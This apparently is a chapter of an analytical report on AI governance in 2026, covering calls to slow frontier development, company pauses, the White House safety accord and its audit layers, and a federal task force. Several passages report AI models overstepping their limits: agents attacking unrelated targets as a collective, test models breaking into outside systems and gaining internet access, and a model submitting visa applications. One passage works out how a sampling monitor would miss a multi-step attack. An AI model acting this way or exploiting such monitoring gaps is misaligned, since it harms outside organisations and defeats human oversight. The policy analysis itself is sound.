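Not all the signatories thought the time to slow down had come. Amodei concluded within seven weeks that it had. In its corporate response to the statement, OpenAI said only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also signed, resigned in September with a warning about the threat to humanity. These people could all support the statement because it left the timing open, much as parties with different forecasts can sign a conditional agreement.

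Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the request should ideally have been uncontroversial. He argued that without preparation, companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. He has a point, since nobody can build a reliable way to check a competitor's training runs during an emergency. But asking the government for tools required no sacrifice from the signers' employers, so the statement was little evidence of what any company would give up.

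On August 4, Congressman Gottheimer endorsed the employees' statement and went further than they had, calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). He pointed out that Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's had escaped and attacked real organisations.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He was alarmed by the acceleration in AI research and by how OpenAI's agents had behaved as a group. They had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars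 in damage. This was his personal judgement, though he had some inside knowledge. He acknowledged that Anthropic had seen similar but less severe incidents, and urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.
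2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of competition law.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is useful, but AI companies would be inviting their evaluators in, whereas bank supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank.

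In September Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting outside evaluators watch how it developed AI. It did not promise to develop AI more slowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, therefore put the evaluators in the headline alongside the call to slow down.

### What the other company heads endorsed

Altman agreed with Amodei within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the direction of the plan, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The company heads agreed on the general idea of slowing down, which news reports often described as a consensus, but they had committed to much less on specifics.

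| Company head | General support | Specific undertaking in September |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Proposed the plan | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Agreed that AI should slow down and welcomed a federal framework | Embedded evaluators |
| Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | Backed the direction | None reported |
| Musk (xAI) | Backed the direction | None reported |

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. This concession was useful because it removed two excuses OpenAI might have used for delay.

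OpenAI acted on its promise about nine weeks later, on November 16, when it named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site workspace, conversations with employees, a way to resolve disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI calls the arrangement a pilot. It is voluntary, so the company could narrow or end it if the assessors became inconvenient. By the end of November, Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators.

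In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei offers a theory of why one company's restraint might spread in this way. Many recruits, he writes, choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

The case of OpenAI's evaluators fits the theory, but one case cannot establish it. Altman also had other reasons to want outside checks after the summer. The mechanism should work best for practices that are easy to copy. Giving evaluators a desk and a laptop might help a company recruit, and it does not reduce the company's lead. But a company that postpones its next model may lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced one.

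### Why the plan met resistance

President Trump dismissed the alarm as a hoax. David Sacks agreed and suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon had signed the July statement, which suggests that the concern, at least, was not made up for the resignation. Trump later softened his tone. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

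Sacks had a better argument when he asked why AI companies needed Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* for the conservative site Townhall. Any of them could have slowed down alone at any time. The companies could fairly answer that a joint pause carries serious legal risk, and that a company pausing alone might only hand its lead to a less careful one. But a company should still take the precautions it can reasonably take alone, so Sacks's question is a good test of how serious each company was.

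Sacks also suspected the large laboratories of wanting rules that would burden smaller competitors. Critics on the left shared his distrust but drew the opposite conclusion. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. On this view, company heads should not write the rules, even if they are right about the danger.

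The companies' finances gave outsiders another reason for doubt. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings that could break records. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Anthropic listed its shares in November, less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The listing adds many shareholders who may lose money if the company gives up its lead. It does not prove bad faith, since Anthropic needs a great deal of money whatever pace it chooses.

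Some safety advocates doubted that the companies would use extra time well. Amodei argues that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. The companies also hope that AI will speed up safety research, but Lifland calls their plans for this "nebulous".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects to the race to the top. He argues that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence other companies, so it encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", which would make the safety gains too small to justify a faster race. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that his strategy works best for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody can measure how much faster AI has developed because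 of Anthropic, since there is no way to observe the same years without it.

Shortly before Thanksgiving, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei's second essay confirmed some of that reporting, according to VandeHei and Allen.

### The prospects of an agreement with China

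Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require both countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest he described would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

He argued that a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and might become much safer. His model was the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter an attack. The logic is sound if both sides slow down, but inspectors could count missile silos in satellite images, whereas an AI system improving its successor might look from outside like any other work in a data centre. Amodei himself says that governments must take the difficulty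 of verification seriously.

Altman went further in public, calling for a compact between Washington and Beijing in the week of Amodei's first essay, according to *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026). The White House took a smaller step that month, moving to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei applauded it. A hotline could stop an accident from becoming a crisis and might help the officials who use it trust each other a little, but it does not limit what either country builds.

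Amodei's plan combined talks on safety with continued export controls on China, and his November essay asked for three bills intended to restrain the country, including one on chip security. These aims conflict, because Beijing may see a limit on the pace of AI development as another way to keep it behind, especially if the country proposing the limit is also cutting off its supply of chips. But Washington could offer to ease the controls in negotiations, and a country with a comfortable lead can slow down with less risk while it negotiates.

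Lifland would start with an American pause, partly to show China that the United States was serious. A pause would be much more convincing than a speech because it would require a sacrifice, but it would also put a short lead at risk. By early December, neither government had agreed to a slowdown.

### What the companies did on their own

OpenAI stopped some of its work several times in 2026. The first pause came in July, after the break-in. On August 18, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to Axios. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen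 short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

The shelved release is the most impressive of these decisions, because OpenAI gave up a finished product over a bad test result. It is the kind of conduct the Seoul commitments were meant to produce. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long. The training pauses were also short and followed particular failures, so they show that OpenAI could stop when something had gone wrong but not that it could slow its normal pace.

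Anthropic announced that kind of delay on November 30. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no actual or suspected incident prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

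*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the delay as one of several measures. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, and some launches had slipped as a result. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because it may reflect a thorough search, weak initial security or both.

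Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei called this an experiment and said the period might grow. Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose on everyone.

Google DeepMind gave no sign of a similar delay. The day before Anthropic's announcement, it had publicly credited self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow down, for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models, as Constantin notes.

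### How little a six-week delay changes

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the length of the delay.

Lifland and his colleagues got this figure from their computer model of AI progress, which can simulate how policies would change the dates of future milestones. The median is the middle of a wide range of simulated outcomes. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the company can use them when training begins.

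The same model suggests that waiting periods matter more. Lifland considers two milestones. The first is when AI can do the work of the best human AI researchers, and so fully automate AI research. The second is when it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
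| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Unlike Anthropic's one-time postponement, a waiting period applies to each new generation of models. It also slows the process at the point where one model starts to help build the next. The longer delay to the second milestone makes sense if AI research compounds, because delaying one improvement also delays those that depend on it.

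These estimates probably overstate the effect of waiting periods. For the 60- to 90-day version, Lifland assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model, although Amodei proposed it only for models with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland acknowledges that the figure of two to three days may be slightly too low. All the results depend on a disputed forecast of how much AI will speed up its own development, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than any single number.

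Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose customers and much of its lead by delaying, even if the delay barely changes when somebody builds a dangerous model. The lone pacer in the pace-or-race example is in the same position. Anthropic was also trying to protect the model's weights better, which would be worthwhile even if the delay gave the world no extra time.

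### The November plan and Sacks's reply

Amodei's second essay asked Congress to impose similar restraints on every frontier developer. The most novel part of his outline concerned recursive self-improvement. Amodei pointed out that companies had long used AI for mundane tasks, such as writing code to filter data, which didn't need to be banned. At the other extreme, models might build their successors without any human involvement or understanding, which he thought dangerous for any company to attempt. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would avoid having to decide where between these extremes the danger begins, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially if it proved too short.

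The outline would also cover more of what happens inside companies than most earlier proposals. Developers would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. This matters because the summer's incidents happened during tests, before any release.

Amodei gave up two protections that his industry would like to have. He wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if its carelessness caused harm. If research on biased mediators is a guide, an interested party will usually try to slip some relief for its own side into an agreement. Amodei's outline contained less such relief than the bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

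Sacks nevertheless called the plan "regulatory capture" because of what compliance would cost makers of small custom models. But Amodei wrote his requirements for frontier models and the companies that build them, so a business adapting a small model to sort invoices should be unaffected. A start-up trying to catch up with Anthropic would be affected, and it would have to pay for evaluators and audits before it had the revenue of an established company. Congress could reduce that expense by having the government pay for the testing, but the waiting period would still delay the start-up.

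### No signed agreement by December

By December 5, 2026, no frontier developers had announced a signed agreement to slow down if the others did too. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made sacrifices, but each had acted alone and could undo its decision without breaking a promise to the other. Amodei described Anthropic's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and the White House accord of September was also voluntary.

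The leading laboratories had not settled on what an agreement should limit. On November 30, three of them called for restraint within hours of each other. Amodei wanted more time between generations of models. Altman and Greg Brockman wanted their cap on superintelligence, and warned that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Hassabis backed a global pact on human control.

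These ideas are compatible, but enforcing them would require very different checks. An evaluator inside a company could use the company's records to check whether it had waited 60 days before using a new model for research. Checking a limit on superintelligence would require an agreed way to compare AI with people, and a principle of human control would have to be defined before anyone could test it. OpenAI called its proposal a starting point for shared standards, which left room to negotiate what those standards should measure.

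## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, during the argument over a slowdown, six AI companies signed a one-page agreement at the White House on how each would check its own safety controls. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wanted the industry to slow down, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had advised running as fast as possible. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted the text that both men accepted, which makes the accord the clearest case so far of the head of a large platform mediating in this dispute.

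The accord's name is misleading. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, the same day, President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. The accord therefore covers the AI these companies already build, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang was leading the push for the new name. The change could confuse the older debate, because in federal vocabulary a call to prohibit superintelligence now sounds like a call to prohibit all AI.

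### From a state dinner to a draft

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, combining Gold's reporting for Semafor with Politico's. Zuckerberg and Johnson sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang about principles the executives could take to their next meeting with Trump. He circulated a draft before that meeting, a White House lunch, and Huang helped gather support for it among the guests.

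Semafor relied on one person familiar with the matter and two others who confirmed the story. Politico spoke to five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text before the lunch. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

All these sources are anonymous, and some may have wanted Zuckerberg to get the credit or the blame. But two newsrooms reported the same story, and Zuckerberg promoted the accord to reporters on the day, so the outline is probably right. The officials' changes are unknown. They may have tidied the wording or removed a stricter term.

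The accord was signed less than a week after the dinner where it was first discussed. The Frontier Model Forum's members, by contrast, spent about a year agreeing on terms for warning each other about jailbreaks. A short text with no penalties is much easier to agree on quickly because it gives a company's lawyers less to object to.

House Speaker Mike Johnson had his own reasons to want an agreement. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he said that he had been urging the meeting for weeks, that consensus in Congress had been "elusive", and that much of what its bipartisan AI groups had produced in 2024 was already obsolete. As Speaker, he largely controls which bills reach the House floor, and none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached it by mid-September. The companies' pledge gave him some progress to announce without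 holding a vote.

Trump wanted to show that an industry divided over safety could still govern itself. Johnson said that nobody else could have assembled the meeting, which is flattery but has some truth in it. Although Zuckerberg could write a draft, he would have had trouble getting Amodei, Huang and Elon Musk into one room to discuss it at such short notice.

### The lunch and the Roosevelt Room

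The White House expected 31 guests, according to Stanciuc's *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (2026). About two dozen were chief executives. Most of the account of what they said to each other comes from a Wall Street Journal report, which the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) retells in *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026).

Over lunch in the East Room, Trump and Johnson got the AI companies to agree to the principles. When Amodei raised safety concerns, Zuckerberg replied that the whole industry could best address them by putting the principles into practice.

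Amodei's main worry that month was that AI was improving faster than anyone could learn to control it. Zuckerberg answered with a proposal about who should check the controls. Mediators often make progress this way, by setting aside the main disagreement and settling a question people can agree on. An auditor who finds a broken monitoring system does some good however fast AI is developing. But if capabilities are improving faster than the controls, confirming that last year's controls still work would not help much.

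After lunch, a smaller group of executives moved to the Roosevelt Room with White House aides and advisers to finalise the text. There, Huang and others asked Amodei why he publicly described AI's abilities and risks in such extreme terms. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest with the public and not to play down the danger. The executives then gathered around Trump outside the White House and presented the industry as united. Stan retold the exchange in The Next Web, which had not independently verified it. Neither account names Zuckerberg as one of the questioners.

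The clash was mild, as far as anyone has reported, but its timing put Amodei at a disadvantage. Other executives were questioning him, the best-known supporter of a slowdown, in a group that included presidential aides, and the wording he was about to sign was not yet final. Sam Altman, his nearest ally on the subject, was presenting new products at OpenAI's developer conference. Greg Brockman, who had helped fund the super PAC Leading the Future, signed for OpenAI instead.

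Amodei had his own access to Trump and had dined privately with him shortly before, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. ifeng dates the dinner to the Sunday, two days before the lunch, and describes it as their first face-to-face talk. No report connects the dinner to any phrase in the accord.

The accounts also name no safety advocate from outside the companies among the drafters. They mention Zuckerberg, Huang and administration officials, and trace the drafting to a conversation with Johnson. An official may have consulted an outside expert without anyone reporting it. On the public evidence, though, the companies that would have to follow the text wrote it with an administration that opposed regulating them.

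### One page, clause by clause

The text begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The rest follows the same pattern, with each company making promises about itself that do not depend on what other companies do. This keeps the risk under competition law low, since the companies are not agreeing to restrict what they sell. It also gives a developer no assurance that its rivals will hold back if it does.

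The companies then promise "four layers of controls and audits". The layers resemble how large corporations check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The Indian news agency ANI quoted most of the wording in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, a report carried by Free Press Journal.

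Companies must use internal controls to monitor the abilities and alignment of their models "during training and deployment" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The second half clearly responds to the summer, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. It is also the accord's strongest promise, because "ensure" leaves little room for a model that escapes despite everyone's best efforts. The clause also covers training, an advance on the 2023 commitments, which focused on tests before release. But it sets no threshold. If a company discovers that its model can help make a chemical weapon, it has done the monitoring it promised, and the layer does not specify when it should stop.

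Each company must "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. This would be new for some developers, since most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not provide for an internal audit.

On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A team that only advises executives would not have helped much in that case. Under the accord, the team also reports to a committee of the board, which gives it another way to raise warnings.

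Companies must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

The words "as intended" limit this promise considerably, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company designs a monitor that reads a random one in ten of its AI agents' actions. If the monitor does so, the auditor can report that it is operating as intended, even though an attack that took five actions would escape it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). An auditor allowed to judge whether the controls were adequate would object to this design, but the clause covers only whether the controls operate as designed.

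An independent board committee must receive the auditors' reports, make sure the company fixes what the auditors find, and oversee the people who run the controls.

The strength of this layer depends on who controls the board. Directors can stand up to a chief executive they can dismiss. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who pressed him too hard. Among the signers, the clause is therefore least likely to constrain Zuckerberg, who reportedly drafted it, and any other founder with majority voting control.

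webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) includes two shorter provisions after the four layers. The companies agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards and practices as models improve. They also say that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they will take the steps whether or not a law requires them.

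The sentence on future laws is a small concession by Huang, who had said that month that he wanted no new AI laws. Safety advocates can quote it to any signer who later opposes compulsory audits. Accelerationists can use it too, because "these steps" are audits and committees. A company could support a law requiring them and argue that the industry had never agreed to anything stricter, such as giving the government power to block a model.

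### What the page leaves out

None of the four layers limits the pace of development. A company can carry out all four without delaying a model's training or release, or making the model less capable than planned. The layers also don't mention recursive self-improvement, which was the main reason Amodei gave for wanting to slow down.

As signed, the accord had no penalties, timeline or outside enforcer. Trump called it "morally binding", so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. A breach might also be illegal if it involved deception, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors, and regulators have used that law against companies that broke public promises about privacy. They might do the same to a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned, though probably not to one that accurately described a weak audit.

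The layers also include no special rules for open models, although neither a developer's controls nor its auditor can reach downloaded copies. A stricter accord might have required the auditor to finish before the company published the weights. Zuckerberg and Huang both favour open models, and the accord leaves the decision to publish entirely to the developer.

A comparison with Amodei's proposal of September 12 gives a rough idea of where the compromise landed.

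| Subject | Amodei's proposal | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Evaluators who work inside the company | An auditor or evaluator who partners with the company |
| What they check | Whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and how it trains models | Whether the company's controls work as it intended |
| What rivals agree on | Common standards and limits on unchecked progress | Regular meetings about standards |
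| Role of government | Support for an agreement between developers, and talks with other countries | Possible laws "over time" |

The accord therefore took up a weaker version of Amodei's first step (outside evaluation) and the less controversial half of his second, but dropped the limits. This was still some progress for those who had been asking for outside checks, particularly because Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had not matched the promise of embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI made that month.

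### Who signed

Trump signed the accord, along with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Zuckerberg for Meta. Official lists in December named SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX now owns xAI.

Musk's signature was an achievement because xAI had stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments and some safety advocates regarded it as the least careful of the large American developers. Nvidia's signature mattered less for the pace of AI development because the company makes most of its money selling chips, although it also trains models.

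Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Stan gives no reason. A general dislike of voluntary pledges seems an unlikely explanation, because both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, and Microsoft went on to sign the Paris Call in November. Zuckerberg described the text as one "that the whole industry could come to", but it lacked the support of two of the industry's largest companies.

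No Chinese developer signed either, though the idea had come up at a dinner for China's president.

### A start, or enough

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg used the same words outside the White House and said the companies would do more. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that in his public remarks that day, he stressed that people needed to trust that the technology works as intended. Both men could easily use the phrase "a start" because it left open what would come next. Amodei made his meaning clear in November, when he asked Congress for binding rules.

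David Sacks treated the accord as sufficient. In a post on X, he credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for the technology's safety. Basu interprets the post as a declaration of "mission accomplished". Sacks had already said that safety was the developers' own job. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to "a constitution", although a constitution usually sets up someone to enforce it.

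Some observers outside the argument read the accord much as Sacks did, but without his enthusiasm. Writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. At the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to welcome a voluntary scheme, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

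Thirteen days before the lunch, twenty safety groups had objected to this kind of arrangement in a letter to Senate leaders, asking for binding standards set by government. The accord contained no binding standards and none set by government. It went further towards meeting the Future of Life Institute's narrower complaints about developers' safety frameworks. It promised the independent audits that some frameworks lacked, and its board committees could help clarify who makes decisions, but it set no numerical thresholds.

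The critics' larger fear was that a pledge would take the place of a law. So far the evidence is mixed. The accord did not stop members of Congress from proposing stronger bills, and by December 4 all three serious ones would have let the government block dangerous models. But the accord gave the administration a reason to say that the industry was already dealing with the problem. The bills also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

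### Zuckerberg and Huang as go-betweens

Zuckerberg had clearly sided with the accelerationists in his August essay, in which he opposed holding back a model for even a month. He and Huang also argued against a proposal by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI that developers coordinate with the government to slow down if necessary. Politico noted that both men had largely dismissed critics who think AI could threaten human existence.

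The accord also suited Zuckerberg's business interests. Meta was spending heavily on AI and, through its super PAC, on state elections. Under the accord, companies would arrange their own checks, an alternative to the national regulator that Trump had discussed with Zuckerberg in August. ifeng reports that Zuckerberg spoke often with administration officials, including commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, while they settled the principles. Lutnick's department runs the government's main centre for testing AI models, but the four layers give that centre no role.

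Zuckerberg also needed the president's goodwill. Trump had attacked Meta for suspending his accounts after the riot at the Capitol on January 6, 2021. During Trump's second term, Meta settled his lawsuit over the suspension, ended its fact-checking programme, hired executives friendly to him and donated to projects he supported. This history helped Zuckerberg get a hearing at the White House, but it also gave him a strong reason to draft only what Trump would want to sign. His reported but disputed role in stopping Trump's order on testing models in May was a further complication for safety advocates.

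Huang's stake is simpler. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run their models, so it could lose orders from many customers at once in a general slowdown, while compulsory audits of those customers would cost it very little. He was also useful for gathering support, because most large AI companies depend on Nvidia's chips and have good reason to listen to him. Seated beside Trump at the White House, he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." A chipmaker can sincerely believe this, since customers who distrust AI will buy less of it, and still oppose any measure that slows its sales.

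None of this rules them out as mediators. Research on biased mediators suggests that someone in Zuckerberg's position is most believable when he asks his own side to make concessions, as he did here. Accelerationists who wanted to be left alone accepted outside auditors, board oversight and a statement that laws might one day make sense. A safety advocate with the same draft would probably have found it much harder to persuade Musk and Huang.

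However, the signers conceded little. A safety team, an auditor's fee and a few board meetings are small expenses for companies of this size, and no signer had to accept any delay. The final text's terms on pace were entirely compatible with what Zuckerberg had written in August. It is hard to tell whether he sought the most that both sides could accept or started from the most that he could accept. It would help to know what Amodei asked for in the Roosevelt Room and who refused it.

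The reporting also does not establish that Zuckerberg carried proposals back and forth. He circulated a draft and Huang gathered support for it, which looks more like sponsoring a petition than mediating between two parties. The officials' edits and the final session, which Amodei attended, bring it closer to a negotiation. Perhaps Zuckerberg is best described as the deal's drafter and sponsor, while Trump and Johnson, who did not run AI companies, did much to get everyone to agree.

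This kind of access can also fade quickly. *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026) reports that the White House called off a technology panel that was to include both men in early November, after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections. Neither man was obviously out of favour, but a president who worries about voters' dislike of AI may be less keen to appear with the people who sell it. An accord that depends on his attention could suffer too.

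### The Super Intelligence Force

The accord named no enforcer, but in October the administration partly filled that gap by setting up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which helped fund Leading the Future.

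The task force formally adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord, and Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

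The reporting system would go beyond the accord, whose four layers send information to a company's board and not to the government. The task force's first case gave it a reason to want such a system: an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications. That week, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not accept late notification or inadequate fixes, and that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

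It is not clear what they would do about such a failure. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg. Officials do have powers they could use. In June, an export order forced Anthropic to take two models offline, and a company that hid an incident might reasonably fear something similar. But that order followed reports of a security problem and had no connection to a pledge, and a company cannot easily predict when officials will use a power that nobody has tied to the accord. Nuclear operators, by contrast, knew which agency could close a reactor and roughly what would lead it to do so.

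### The dates set in December

On December 3, more than nine weeks after the signing, the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Semafor first reported the news, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes its report. The White House published the commitments that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The table compares them with the four layers.

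| Layer | Date agreed in December | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap and timeline announced by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 | The roadmap, but the standards only if a company publishes them |
| Internal team | Formed by December 31 | Whether the company says it has one |
| External auditor | Hired by December 31 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
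| Board committee | Aim to meet by January 31 to review compliance | Whether it met, if the company reports it |

The roadmaps should include plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). By the same date, the companies must also announce a process for controls that stop models from entering technical systems in unexpected ways.

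These dates improve the accord considerably because outsiders can now tell when a company is late, as they could with the Seoul deadline for safety frameworks. The dates also fall before the task force's 120 days run out, so officials could consider the companies' performance when deciding what the government should do.

Several of the deadlines still require little. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of the year, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that they have no deadline for finishing an audit. They also have no deadline for putting all the safeguards into practice. The White House described the measures as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet, and it did not define the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty.

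Each company also sets its own minimum standards. One might bar its models from the internet during training while another only records what its models do online, and both could announce in January that their standards were in place.

Faisal also reports that the task force will now deal with the six companies through the Frontier Model Forum. One channel is more convenient than six, but the Forum's membership doesn't match the list of signatories. At the end of 2025, its known members included Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, but not xAI or Nvidia, which did. The arrangement might draw Microsoft and Amazon into the work on standards, but it also puts an industry body between the government and the companies the government is supposed to be watching.

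The same meeting also produced a statement on encryption. Amid speculation about a breakthrough that could defeat older methods, the task force and the six companies said that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. Whatever its limits as a safety agreement, the accord had given officials a group they could assemble quickly when something alarming happened.

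### Who picks the auditors and what they may see

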